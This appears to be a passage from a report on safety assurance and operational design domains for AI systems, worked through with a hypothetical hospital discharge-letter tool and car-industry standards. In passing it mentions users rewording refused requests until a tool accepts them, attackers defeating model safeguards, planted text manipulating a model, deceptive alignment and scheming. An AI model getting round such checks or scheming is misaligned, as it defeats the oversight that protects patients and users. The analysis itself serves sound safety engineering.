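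Osborne and Hawkins add an intermediate option, a reduced domain in which the system keeps working under restrictions. A fault in the system, a change in its surroundings, or both can trigger the restrictions. For instance, the motorway car might continue at a lower speed when rain begins, and hand over only if a camera also fails.

### Khlaaf's domain for AI systems

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a report published by the security company Trail of Bits, proposes extending the ODD from cars to AI systems in general. It argues that the lack of an ODD has made the risks of general-purpose models intractable to evaluate. The proposed ODD has five categories, and organisations can add their own.

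- **Application.** This is the field of use, such as human health, law or finance. A model that companies use in several fields needs a separate assessment for each intended use, because the same fault can have different causes and consequences.
- **Users and agents.** These include the person who uses the product, the people it makes decisions about, the people whose data trained it, and the workers who labelled that data. For any "human in the loop", the assessor must specify the role. A person might be there to correct errors, to carry responsibility, or simply to slow things down.
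- **Vector.** This is the part of the system through which a hazard arises or spreads. Examples are training data, input data, source code, the user interface and maintenance.
- **Protected characteristics.** The list includes age, disability, language, race, pregnancy and migration status. Khlaaf includes it because most harms from AI fall disproportionately on protected groups.
- **Assets.** These are things the organisation needs to protect, such as data, computing power, money and staff.

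Assessors go through the categories and ask what could go wrong when the categories interact. They record each hazard in a table row with its source, trigger and possible effects, and a field for each category. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data did not properly represent some groups. The application is human health, the vector is training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the effect is that the classifier may miss a cancer.

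Each row also has a hazard risk index, in a format Khlaaf takes from a US military standard. A number gives the severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and a letter gives the frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The skin-cancer hazard has an index of 2B, which means critical and probable. The team then adds mitigations and recalculates the index, repeating both steps until it has removed all undesirable risk.

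The likelihood letter is the weak part of the index. Khlaaf leaves determining likelihoods to future research, because the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. The five categories can help a team find a hazard but not estimate how often it will occur.

### A model that drafts discharge letters

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which treatments to continue. A hospital doctor will read, correct and sign each draft. Khlaaf's categories fit this example easily, although Khlaaf does not use it.

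| Category | Entry for the letter tool | A hazard that the entry brings to light |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Human health: letters for adults going home from general wards | Staff use the tool for a transfer to a nursing home, which needs different details |
| Users and agents | The doctor who signs, the patient, the family doctor | The hospital doctor signs without reading |
| Vector | Notes and prescription list, a free-text box for instructions, updates to the model | The prescription list is out of date and the draft repeats it |
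| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, pregnancy | The draft leaves out that the patient needs an interpreter |
| Assets | Patient records, staff time | The letter contains another patient's details |

In the case of the out-of-date prescription list, a doctor stops a blood thinner for a patient with a serious bleed and records this in a note, but forgets to update the list. The draft therefore includes an instruction for the family doctor to continue the drug. The patient could die, so the severity is 1. If this kind of error occurs in one draft in 500 during a trial, the index is 1C, because Khlaaf gives "occasional" (C) as a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. The hospital then changes the software so that it produces a draft only after a doctor has confirmed the list. If the error occurs in fewer than one draft in a thousand during a second trial, the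 index improves to 1D, with the severity still at 1 because the patient could still die.

The exercise shows that the bands can be too wide. If the hospital sends 100 letters a day, "occasional" covers anything from one dangerous draft every ten days to ten a day. Both rates produce the index 1C, although most hospitals would respond to them very differently. The team would also have to decide whether to count errors per letter, per patient or per year.

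The intended use is drafting letters for a doctor to check. A tired junior doctor typing "what dose should she go home on?" into the free-text box is reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it is so easy to foresee that a safety case would need to cover it.

### Measuring rain and guessing intentions

Khlaaf's categories are useful for identifying hazards but less useful for setting a boundary. The motorway domain permits only fair weather, so a car in a storm is outside it. In the hospital's table, "language" is a reminder to consider patients who speak little English, but it does not exclude them. To set a boundary, the hospital would have to add permitted values, such as patients over 18, four named wards, and doctors who have logged in.

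Software can check these conditions more easily than a car can measure rain. The patient's age is in the record, so a few lines of ordinary code can stop the tool from opening for a child. A language model's domain can therefore be partly measurable if the model runs inside a product with structured information about its surroundings.

The free-text box makes the domain's boundary hard to define. "Write that 10 milligrams of morphine controlled her pain" is a request for drafting, and "say what dose would control her pain" is a request for clinical advice. "Add a suitable dose" is somewhere in between, and two doctors might disagree about whether it belongs in the domain. Engineers can express a rainfall limit in millimetres per hour and check the sensor against a rain gauge, but they have no comparable instrument for topics or intentions. Doctors can also get around a language boundary on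 purpose by rewording a refused request until the tool accepts it, whereas people have no control over rainfall.

The hospital could add a classifier, a second model that estimates whether each request belongs in the domain. If 100 of every 100,000 requests were outside the domain, a classifier that caught 95 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be correct, and doctors might soon learn to ignore them. Rain sensors also give false alarms, but engineers can correct for a known error by setting the sensor to trigger early. Making the classifier more sensitive in the same way would produce more false alarms.

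A simpler solution is to replace the text box with a button marked "draft letter". This prevents most requests for advice but makes the tool somewhat less convenient. The notes that the model reads are still free text, however. The letter to the family doctor has to preserve the meaning of a phrase such as "hold until clinic review", and this cannot be confirmed by checking a database field.

### Micro-ODDs

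Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, would place little trust in the AI and surround it with guards, simpler components that check its behaviour and can override it. The most trustworthy guard is a backup that engineers build and verify by conventional methods, without AI. But such a guard is crude. A radar-based emergency brake, for example, may intervene too often, and hard braking is dangerous on a fast road.

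Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into "micro-ODDs", small sets of conditions that each have their own backup guard. In traffic, the guard could be forward-looking radar with emergency braking. On the open highway, it could be cameras that look further ahead, with conventional image processing and speed control. A detector identifies which micro-ODD the car is in and selects the matching guard. The boundaries depend on what the guards can reliably do, so they may not correspond to those of an ordinary ODD. Bloomfield and Rushby expect fewer false alarms and gentler interventions.

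The design depends on the detector selecting the right guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task is fairly simple and that the detector might work without AI, or with AI simple enough to trust. They propose the design but report no trial of it.

They are less hopeful about language models. A guard needs the context to assess an output, and they point out a lack of ways to perceive that context without AI. A guard that uses a second language model to interpret the first may make the same mistakes. But they think a system with a specific function is much easier to analyse than a general-purpose one, and that limiting the function also removes some hazards. A medical advice system, for example, doesn't need to be able to ask its language model how to make chemical weapons.

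Micro-ODDs might work for some language tasks, such as parts of the discharge letters. The hospital's records already show whether a patient takes a blood thinner, is pregnant or has failing kidneys. Ordinary code could read those fields and select a matching check, such as comparing every blood thinner in the draft with the pharmacy's record. This would work for drug names and doses, which a program can find and compare, but not for a misleading summary of a conversation about the patient's prognosis.

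### Writing and enforcing a domain for language models

In 2024 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which assesses advanced AI, listed design domains among the structured methods for AI safety, although it called them "Observational Design Domains".

More recent work covers how to specify and enforce an operational design domain, often without using that term. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) argues that giving an AI system knowledge about a field is not enough. Designers should also identify the field's technical, regulatory, institutional and normative constraints, and put them into a "domain interface" between the system and its surroundings. They can then use the constraints to guide, restrict and evaluate the system's behaviour. For the hospital, the constraints would include data-protection law and the rule that a doctor must sign every letter. These constraints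 are closer to a boundary than Khlaaf's categories are, because they define what the system may or may not do.

A developer can give the constraints to the model as written instructions, but enforcement then depends on the model following them. The benchmark *GuideBench* (2025) tests how well agents built on language models follow guidelines for a particular domain. A score on such a test would be useful evidence for the hospital if the test's guidelines resembled its own.

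*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) favours symbolic guardrails for domain-specific agents. These are explicit rules that ordinary software enforces without relying on the model's judgement. The paper distinguishes domain-specific agents from general-purpose ones by the range of tasks they support. It counts coding agents such as Claude Code as general-purpose because they can edit files, run commands and use the internet. The hospital's tool is domain-specific, and a suitable rule would let it open only the record of the patient who is going home. The rule holds whatever somebody types into the free-text box, so nobody has to infer the intention behind the text. It could prevent the leak of another patient's details, but it cannot determine whether a sentence in the letter is true.

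Developers also need to notice when the environment has changed since they defined the domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring for such changes with methods that flag inputs unlike those in the training data. The paper is about physical systems such as vehicles, however, and in language the unusual inputs are often not the forbidden ones. A forbidden question about a dose would probably pass because it uses the same words as many ordinary letters, while a letter about a very rare disease might be flagged even though it is within the tool's intended use.

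When the tool does detect that it is outside its domain, it needs something like the minimum risk strategy in the York guidance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that agents in high-stakes fields ask for clarification or abstain rather than make a confident error. Abstaining is safer for the letter tool than stopping is for a car on a motorway, since the doctor can write the letter by hand and the patient only has to wait. This fallback will be less reliable after a few years if the hospital's younger doctors have never written a discharge letter themselves.

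## Whether a safety claim can cover unbounded uses

The hospital that wanted help with discharge letters could describe its wards, its doctors and the one job it had in mind. The company that trained the model may never have heard of the hospital, and it sells the same model to law firms, schools and toy makers. Several safety engineers argue that such a company cannot make a safety claim about its model at all, however much it tests. Set out in steps, the argument is:

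1. Hazards and evidence have meaning only relative to an environment.
2. Developers supply general-purpose models for uses that they have not listed.
3. Evidence from listed uses does not bound a model's behaviour in unlisted ones.
4. Therefore nobody can make a safety claim for the model as such.

The robot in the care home and the factory illustrated the first premise. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) states its strongest form, that AI models "cannot be safe in isolation" and "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Testers can measure a model's reliability in isolation, but Dobbe argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A very accurate face-recognition system can help a government persecute people. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet pilots fly safely with them because they get fresh measurements and know how to respond to a sudden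 change.

As for the second premise, developers often cannot list a model's uses. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), they discover what a model can do after training it, whereas traditional engineers define a system's capabilities first. Feakins, Habli and Morgan report in *What's Your Context* (2025) that general-purpose AI is already part of safety-critical systems as different as clinical assistants and software that explains a self-driving car's decisions.

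The first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds after launch in 1996, is an example of the third premise. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so a number in the program grew too large for the space reserved for it. Years of successful flights on Ariane 4 had not shown that the software would work on Ariane 5.

People who test language models sometimes make the same point about their own results. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes a set of tests for a single use, in which an adult in Western Europe or North America chats in English with a general-purpose assistant. It warns that a good result does not automatically extend to therapy, financial advice or customer service.

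### The comparison with type certification

Khlaaf calls the evaluation of general-purpose models "intractable" because they have so many uses, each with its own risks. She compares this with aviation, where a manufacturer seeks approval under part 21 of the US aviation regulations for a particular design against specific airworthiness requirements. Nobody has a standard way to certify a "generic" vehicle for every domain. She considers it unproductive to assume that assessors must first learn to evaluate a model for all conceivable tasks.

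The comparison with aviation only partly supports the critics. The Federal Aviation Administration also certifies engines, and a manufacturer can sell one engine for several types of aeroplane. The certificate still limits how the engine may run, and the regulator still examines the aeroplane with the engine installed. A type certificate contains little about why people fly. The same airliner can carry tourists, soldiers or a kidney for transplant, because weight, speed and altitude affect its structure and the purpose of the trip does not. So a safety claim in aviation can cover purposes that nobody listed, as long as they affect safety only through a few quantities that engineers can limit. Much of the dispute about AI models is over whether they have any such quantities.

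Khlaaf and Dobbe also disagree about how serious the problem is. If evaluation is only intractable, better methods might make it possible. Dobbe follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in holding that a claim about software is meaningless without its context, in which case no improvement in testing would help.

### How much a clean test record shows

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer runs 3,000 tests that represent the listed uses of its model, and the model fails none of them. By the 3/*n* rule from the robot example, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate in those uses is below about 0.1 per cent. But 5 per cent of real use happens in a context that the tests did not cover. The tests provide no information about that context, so the only limit they justify there is 100 per cent. For all uses together, the worst case is

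> 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%

The 3,000 tests do not justify a limit below 5.1 per cent, so a developer who wants to claim one needs some other reason to believe it. This holds even though nobody expects the model to fail in every unfamiliar use, and its failure rate there might be lower than in the tested uses.

More tests of the same kind barely help. With a million clean tests, the first term almost disappears and the limit is still 5 per cent. If *w* is the untested share of use and *u* is the highest failure rate that could occur there, the limit is

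> (1 − *w*) × 3/*n* + *w* × *u*

Once *n* is large, the developer has to reduce *w* or justify a lower *u*. Reducing *w* to 0.5 per cent would lower the limit to about 0.6 per cent. If *w* stayed at 5 per cent but the developer could show that *u* was at most 2 per cent, the limit would be about 0.2 per cent.

The formula counts all failures equally, which may make the model look safer than it is. A bad recipe and a bad prescription each count as one failure, though the prescription could do more harm. The untested 5 per cent might include all the prescriptions.

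### Harms that need a particular ability

The first premise is too strong for harms that a model is unable to cause. For example, if a model cannot help anyone create a certain kind of computer worm, *u* is zero for that harm in both listed and unlisted uses. An inability argument therefore covers every environment.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for outputs that are harmful however people use them, and the same exception applies to test results. The MLCommons paper covers a narrow use case, small talk in English, but it points out that there are almost no uses in which a model should justify violence or provide access to child abuse material. A test for such outputs is therefore informative well beyond that use case.

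Developers often set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they must add safeguards. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), these thresholds mainly show that a harm is possible and often leave out who is trying to cause it and with what resources. Older industries instead limit the risk itself. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

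The threat landscape matters even to an inability argument, because the ability that a harm requires can change. If criminals begin selling the hardest part of the worm ready-made, a weaker model can help with the rest, so the developer has to know something about the environment. This objection is serious for a model just below the threshold, but much less so for a model that cannot write working code, which would be of little use to the worm's creators whatever they could buy.

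Many harms do not require any special ability. A fairly weak model can discriminate against job applicants or copy an out-of-date prescription into a discharge letter. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to rely on models' inability to cause harm, but they acknowledge that capabilities are far from the only source of risk, and mention failures in high-risk settings and the diffuse effects of widespread use. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds are poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights, which a model's performance may not reveal.

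Even critics from safety engineering seem willing to make some claims without tying them to a single use. Feakins and colleagues give an example argument whose top-level claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support it by addressing two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the other involves chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Besides test results, they include controls from the design of training to monitoring after release.

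### Open access as an operating context

Buhl and colleagues hold that a developer can define a context without first listing uses. They define "operational context" roughly as the setting in which people use the model, and they treat who can access the model and how as its key elements. On this view, "anyone with a free account, through an API" describes a context although it mentions no tasks.

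That description does exclude some possibilities. Users cannot alter the weights, and the developer can log requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. A developer that published the weights would create a different context, and its safety case could not rely on any of those controls.

The developer can narrow the context further by forbidding certain uses in a usage policy, or by using access tiers to reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted users, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Some developers publish statistics on how people use their models, which could help estimate *w* in the formula above.

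These measures narrow the context only as far as they work in practice. Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case that excludes a use, such as medical diagnosis, may have to explain how the developer will prevent it. People will ask a chatbot about their symptoms whatever the policy says, so this is reasonably foreseeable misuse. Access tiers are easier to enforce, but they restrict who uses the model more than how they use it.

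Usage statistics describe past uses, usually in broad categories such as "writing", which would include both a birthday invitation and a phishing email. Rare uses are also easy to miss. If one conversation in ten million concerns a particular dangerous task, a random sample of a million conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. Missing such a rare use matters little for product planning, but one conversation might be enough to cause catastrophic harm.

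*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) calls for safety to be considered in the context of a system's users, environments and changing behaviour. A safety claim that covers use by anyone for anything specifies little about users or environments. Buhl and colleagues accept that such a broad scope makes assurance hard, since it is "virtually impossible" to assess every risk scenario individually. They think developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications instead of general release, though better methods might make the broad scope workable. They would prefer a broad scope if possible, because people could then use the model for more beneficial purposes.

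Treating public access as a context therefore answers Dobbe's objection better than Khlaaf's. A safety claim about an openly released model can have a definite meaning, and a catastrophe could prove it false. But an assessor still has to deal with all the applications that led Khlaaf to call the task intractable.

### Searching for the worst case

The third premise is about tests that represent ordinary use. Testers can instead look for the conditions in which a model does worst. Suppose that *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the shares of use in different contexts, and *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on are the failure rates there. The overall failure rate is an average, which cannot exceed its largest member:

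> *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … ≤ *q*ₘₐₓ

This holds whatever the shares are, so a developer who knew *q*ₘₐₓ would not need a list of uses.

Engineers already test this way when they know how bad conditions can get. Feakins and colleagues mention tests of bird strikes on propellers. If a propeller survives the heaviest bird it is likely to meet, engineers don't need to repeat the test with lighter birds. Testers cannot rank prompts by severity in this way. A safeguard that withstood months of expert attack might still fail on an ordinary question in Welsh. The worst case testers have found gives only a lower bound on *q*ₘₐₓ, but the safety argument requires an upper bound.

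The worst-case bound may also be too high to be useful. Dobbe quotes the first *International AI Safety Report*, a January 2025 survey by 96 experts, which found that no method at the time could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. If skilled testers can nearly always extract a forbidden answer in some context, *q*ₘₐₓ is close to 100 per cent, and the inequality, though still true, no longer supports a safety claim.

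Worst-case testing probably works better for deliberate misuse than for accidents. Testers can imitate an attacker because they know what the attacker wants, but they have to imagine the circumstances that could cause an accident, such as a nurse pasting two patients' notes into the same request. The 2025 report found that assessments often miss hazards and overestimate or underestimate capabilities because test conditions differ from the real world.

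Feakins and colleagues would rely less on testing. They argue that aeroplanes are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they didn't crash in tests. For a model, such decisions might include removing material about weapons from the training data, which could lower *u* in both listed and unlisted uses. But developers cannot rely on design as heavily as aircraft engineers do because, as Khlaaf points out, design does not determine what a model learns.

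### Processors and operating systems

Other companies also sell products for uses they cannot list. A processor may end up in a toy, a bank or a hospital ventilator, and an operating system runs programs that nobody had written when it went on sale. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in AI as Normal Technology compares trying to make a model that nobody can misuse with trying to make a computer that "can't be used for bad things".

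A processor's manufacturer normally claims that the processor meets its specification, not that it is safe for every use. Meeting the specification means that each instruction produces the stated result within a stated range of temperatures and voltages. This claim does not depend on how customers use the chip, and it can be false. In 1994, a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions. These answers were wrong whatever the divisions were for, but how much the errors mattered depended on the use. Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter one every 27,000 years, while IBM, assuming more divisions and different kinds of numbers, estimated one every 24 days.

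A supplier of a general-purpose product can make useful claims without knowing its uses, but only about correctness. For example, the supplier of an operating system can promise, without knowing what any program does, to keep one program from overwriting another's memory. A manufacturer that builds a general-purpose product into a ventilator still has to show that the ventilator is safe.

Language models have no comparable specification, because a task like drafting a letter has no single right answer the way a division does. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers do write detailed specifications for their models' behaviour, but people can disagree about whether a particular answer meets them. Leveson, whom Dobbe cites, warns that the worst software problems come from not knowing how a program should behave, or even which behaviour to rule out. For many safety-critical uses, Dobbe suggests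 building something simpler than a general-purpose model.

The comparison is also incomplete for misuse. An attacker with an ordinary computer still has to know how to write the attack, but a capable model may supply that knowledge. This is a reason to ask more of a model developer than of a chip maker.

### What remains unsolved about scope

Ziosi and colleagues list unsolved problems at each stage of AI risk management, including four under scope and context.

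The first question is how to include unintended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and how to give companies a reason to do so. Most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Developers increasingly publish documents that describe a model's intended uses and limitations, but the practice is uneven.

It can also be unclear where one organisation's responsibility ends. An existing standard on managing AI calls for each organisation to identify its role, such as provider, producer or customer. But companies like Microsoft and Google are both providers and producers, and a customer who trains a model further starts to look like a producer too. There is no standard way to list everything a product built on a model depends on, or to identify who is responsible for each connection. Some researchers have proposed an "AI bill of materials", similar to a parts list, to help with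 this.

Regulators try to make scoping easier by sorting AI systems into categories, by sector in the United Kingdom and by risk in the European Union. A general-purpose model does not fit neatly into one category, and companies may choose how to describe a system so that the lightest rules apply. Ziosi and colleagues ask how to design categories that withstand such choices and still work across countries with different laws.

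The last of the four is about the people a system affects. One standard for self-driving vehicles lists pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates, among others. Such a list is much harder to draw up for a model whose downstream effects are unclear. Many frameworks recommend consulting the people affected, but organisations have few methods for doing this systematically and seldom use those that exist.

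Ziosi and colleagues classify three of these problems as shortcomings in implementation or application. They classify only the question of boundaries as a challenge to traditional risk management, and they attribute none of the problems to a lack of scientific consensus. This diagnosis is milder than Khlaaf's or Dobbe's because it suggests that people broadly know what to do but are not doing it. It may be too mild for misuse, since they also call the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, particularly for models whose capabilities depend on prompts, tools and surrounding systems.

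The paper also describes a difficulty with timing. Organisations usually set their scope and objectives early, but both depend on what they later learn about the risks. Reactor designers can revise both as they learn, before construction begins. But a model's developer keeps updating it and its customers keep finding new uses for it, so it is unclear when the developer would know enough to settle either.

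## Assuring a model as a component before its use is known

Makers of car parts often have to finish and assure a product before they know which vehicles will contain it. ISO 26262, the international standard on the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, lets the supplier assume a use if it passes the assumptions on to whoever builds the part into a car. The developer of a general-purpose model could try the same approach.

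### A steering lock for an unknown car

ISO 26262 calls a part developed before its use is known a safety element out of context. Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context* reports that component makers were puzzled by the idea at first and many criticised the standard for it, though most now seem to have adapted. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) described early difficulties in applying the concept across carmakers, their direct suppliers and chip makers. The concept appears in Part 10 of the standard, which ISO (2018) describes as informative, so the other parts take precedence if they conflict with it.

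ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from a German electrical industry association, gives microcontrollers and communication software as typical examples. It also analyses the software for a steering-column lock, which stops a thief from turning the wheel of a parked car. ZVEI does not present the lock as an out-of-context element, but it makes a good example of one. Suppose a supplier wants to sell the lock software to several carmakers:

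1. The supplier assumes a use. The software will go into a passenger car and receive the car's speed from another control unit over the internal network.
2. It derives safety requirements from that use. The main one is that the software must never engage the lock while the car is moving. The supplier also chooses an integrity level from A to D, which determines how rigorous its work has to be. Here it chooses D, the strictest.
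3. It builds the software and gathers evidence that the software meets the requirements. One danger is a corrupted message that gives the speed as zero. ZVEI's remedy is to accept a zero only if the message passes a check for corrupted or missing data.
4. It publishes its assumptions in a safety manual. The check cannot reveal that the other control unit measured the speed wrongly, so the manual tells carmakers to supply a speed signal that also meets level D.
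5. The carmaker checks that the assumed requirements match its own and that its car satisfies the assumptions. If they don't match, it adds safety measures or chooses other software.

ZVEI warns that customers can easily overlook the effort the fifth step takes. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the microcontroller manufacturer Microchip, makes the integrator (the company that builds the part into a product) responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption. There can be many of these. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists timing limits and vehicle-level safety mechanisms among the assumptions about use, and electrical characteristics and communication protocols among those about the environment.

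### The assumptions as a contract

Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, treat this arrangement as a contract with two parts. A stands for the assumptions about the component's surroundings and G for what the component guarantees:

> If A holds, the component guarantees G.

The supplier has to establish this conditional statement, while the carmaker has to show that A is true of its car and that G, together with the car's other safeguards, is enough to prevent the accidents in question. If A is false, the software may still behave well, but the supplier's evidence gives no reason to expect it. If a faulty sensor reports zero speed on a motorway and the wheel locks, the supplier has still kept its contract, because the contract does not cover a car with an unreliable speed signal.

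A supplier can offer several contracts for one component. Šljivo and colleagues distinguish strong contracts, which apply in every intended use, from weak ones, which apply only in some. They tried the method on software developed once and used in two construction machines to move a lifting arm to a preset position. If an algorithm's accuracy depends on the machine's physical properties, a claim about accuracy belongs in a weak contract. They generate a separate safety argument for each machine from the contracts that apply to it, because a ready-made argument might include material irrelevant to that machine.

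### Software of unknown origin

Suppliers also sell software that was not developed with a safety standard in mind. According to Šljivo and colleagues, ISO 26262 has two other routes for existing components. The carmaker can qualify the component for its own system or argue that it is proven in use. BSI's *Road vehicles. Functional safety. Supporting processes* lists the qualification of software components as a subject of one part of the standard.

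IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, calls such components SOUP, for "software of unknown provenance". The device maker has to specify what the SOUP must do and which hardware and software it needs, and review any list of known faults that the supplier publishes. Other standards require the supplier to do more of the work. Barrett and colleagues mention the safety manual in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and the "safety application conditions" in the railway standard EN 50129.

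For a hospital that uses a language model over the internet to write discharge letters, the model is more like software of unknown provenance (SOUP) than a safety element out of context. The hospital has few records of the model's development and no safety manual. It could cite the model's record in use, but developers replace their models often, and most earlier users will have used the model for other tasks.

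### One motor, four layouts

McDermid and colleagues object that out-of-context analysis is difficult because the supplier has to consider every way customers might use the part. One of them advised on a flat motor for electric vehicles. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel. In a rear-wheel-drive car, it might fit one to the axle or one to each rear wheel. They found it more complex to deal with this variety than to analyse one actual design.

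They don't go through the failures, but the effects clearly depend on the layout. A car may pull to one side if a motor that drives one wheel stops suddenly, whereas a car whose only motor stops keeps its balance but loses all its power. With four layouts and three kinds of failure (no torque, too much torque and torque in the wrong direction), the supplier has at least twelve cases to analyse, while the maker of one car has perhaps three.

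The supplier could assume a single motor on the rear axle and lose every customer with a different layout. It could also write a weak contract for each layout, but each contract would still need its own analysis. A language model has far more uses than the motor has layouts, so its developer cannot analyse each one. The developer can at most offer a contract about a behaviour that many uses share, such as summarising a document accurately.

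ZVEI notes that out-of-context software often includes functions a customer doesn't need, and that ISO 26262 accepts this if the customer can ensure that they stay inactive, for instance by monitoring which functions the program calls. In aviation, the developer may have to remove the code. A hospital that wants discharge letters needs very little of what a language model can do, but the weights contain no separate code for dose advice that the hospital could delete. The hospital has to restrict the model's inputs and outputs instead.

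### Upstream and downstream safety

Despite their objection, McDermid and colleagues want to connect the developer's safety work (upstream) with the integrator's (downstream). Upstream safety concerns the model's capabilities, such as whether it could evade human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Developers test the model, ask experts to attack it, try it in the field and then refine it. Downstream safety concerns the application and its hazards, and engineers design the system so that no single fault can cause a hazard.

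Upstream developers and downstream engineers may judge the same test result very differently. A downstream engineer may need no more than one unsafe failure per million operations, whereas in upstream evaluations from around 2024, attackers defeated a model's safeguards in tens of per cent of attempts. Discussing these results, McDermid and colleagues point out that whether such a rate is acceptable, however high it seems, depends on the context of use, which upstream frameworks largely leave out.

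McDermid and colleagues consider upstream testing conceptually similar to analysing a safety element out of context. The similarity is limited because a supplier of car parts states a use and derives requirements before testing. The car safety standard ISO 26262 also covers hazards from malfunctions, whereas a model that invents a drug name may be working as built. They therefore compare upstream work with a newer branch of car safety, which covers whether a system is safe even when it works as intended.

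*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) proposes a modular safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). An ethics module addresses safety alongside principles such as privacy and fairness. A system module contains the argument that the whole application is safe, including its monitoring and human oversight. It draws on a model module, which has one version for models trained for a specific purpose and another for general-purpose models. A developer's component safety case would fit in the general-purpose version, which contains claims about capabilities and safeguards. If a hospital connects the model to a search of its own medical guidelines, the hospital has to justify that connection in the purpose-specific version, because the developer's tests did not include it.

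For the modules to fit together, upstream tests have to produce something that downstream engineers can use. McDermid and colleagues suggest types of failure, which they call "deviation classes". The name comes from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers consider each flow in a plant and ask what would happen if it were missing, excessive or of the wrong substance. One deviation class is distributional shift, in which a model is used in conditions unlike its training data. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany, engineers would ask whether the road signs differ, and whether signs that look the same are also the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them.

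Applying the HAZOP prompts to a discharge letter identifies four possible errors: a missing drug, a drug nobody prescribed, a dose ten times too high, and a drug whose name is similar to the correct one. Upstream tests might show how often a model makes each of these errors and what makes them more likely, such as very long records. The hospital would then work out which errors could kill a patient and whether a pharmacist's check would catch them.

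McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative. A conventional system has a narrow scope, so engineers can say what it is deviating from, but it is unclear what an omission would be when somebody asks a general-purpose model for a poem. The work would also have to be automated, for example with tools that inject simulated deviations into a model, because engineers could not do it by hand at this scale.

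A developer could also help by describing a model's training data. McDermid and colleagues say that two models trained on the same data will probably share limitations. A hospital that wants a second model to check the letters therefore needs to know what each was trained on.

### A contract for a language model

Suppose a developer publishes this guarantee, invented for illustration, with version 7 of its model:

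> G: Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the model's summaries contain a name or number that is not in the source document.

The developer does not need to know about discharge letters, and a law firm or an insurer could use the same guarantee. The guarantee depends on four assumptions.

| Assumption | Can the hospital check it? |
|---|---|
| A1. The document is English text of no more than 20 pages | Yes. Ordinary software can check the length and language before sending the document |
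| A2. The product uses the published system prompt and settings, and gives the model no tools | Mostly. The hospital's software sends the prompt and settings, but the developer could add hidden instructions |
| A3. Nobody has planted text in the document to manipulate the model | Partly. The hospital controls who can edit its records, but staff may paste in letters from outside |
| A4. The weights and safeguards that process the request are the ones the developer tested | No. The developer runs the model and can change either without telling anyone |

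The guarantee is a rate, which is unusual for software. ZVEI's guideline states that software does not fail with a certain probability, because a fault either violates a safety requirement or it doesn't. A rate makes more sense for a language model, which can give different answers to the same request. By the 3/*n* rule, about 3,000 summaries without an added name or number would support G, as long as the tests satisfied all four assumptions and used documents similar to those that customers will use.

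The hospital's own confidence depends on the assumptions as well:

> P(error) ≤ P(error when A holds) + P(A fails)

If at least one assumption fails for 2 per cent of letters, the lowest error rate the contract can support is 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 per cent. More testing by the developer would barely lower this figure.

The hospital might try to detect a change of model by summarising 500 standard records every night and checking the summaries for added names and numbers. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, it would find no errors on about 61 per cent of nights (0.999⁵⁰⁰). If an unannounced update doubled the rate, it would still find none on about 37 per cent of nights. The hospital could keep sending letters for weeks before it noticed the difference.

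The developer could solve most of this problem by giving each version a fixed name, keeping it available for a stated period and announcing changes in advance. The developer would also have to disclose when another model answers, such as when Fable's safeguards pass a biology request to an older Claude model.

Even if all four assumptions held, G would not cover the hospital's worst hazard. A draft that copies a blood thinner from an out-of-date prescription list satisfies G because it invents nothing, so the hospital needs its own control for that error. The hospital must also decide whether G is strict enough, since at 100 letters a day G allows almost one invented name or number every ten days.

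### Component safety cases from developers

Barrett and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that customers would benefit from component safety cases, but that developers of the most capable models do not make them available. They had tried to use Google DeepMind's published safety case as a component safety case for their fictional robot company. In that case, Google DeepMind claimed that scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, could not cause severe harm when Google used the model internally.

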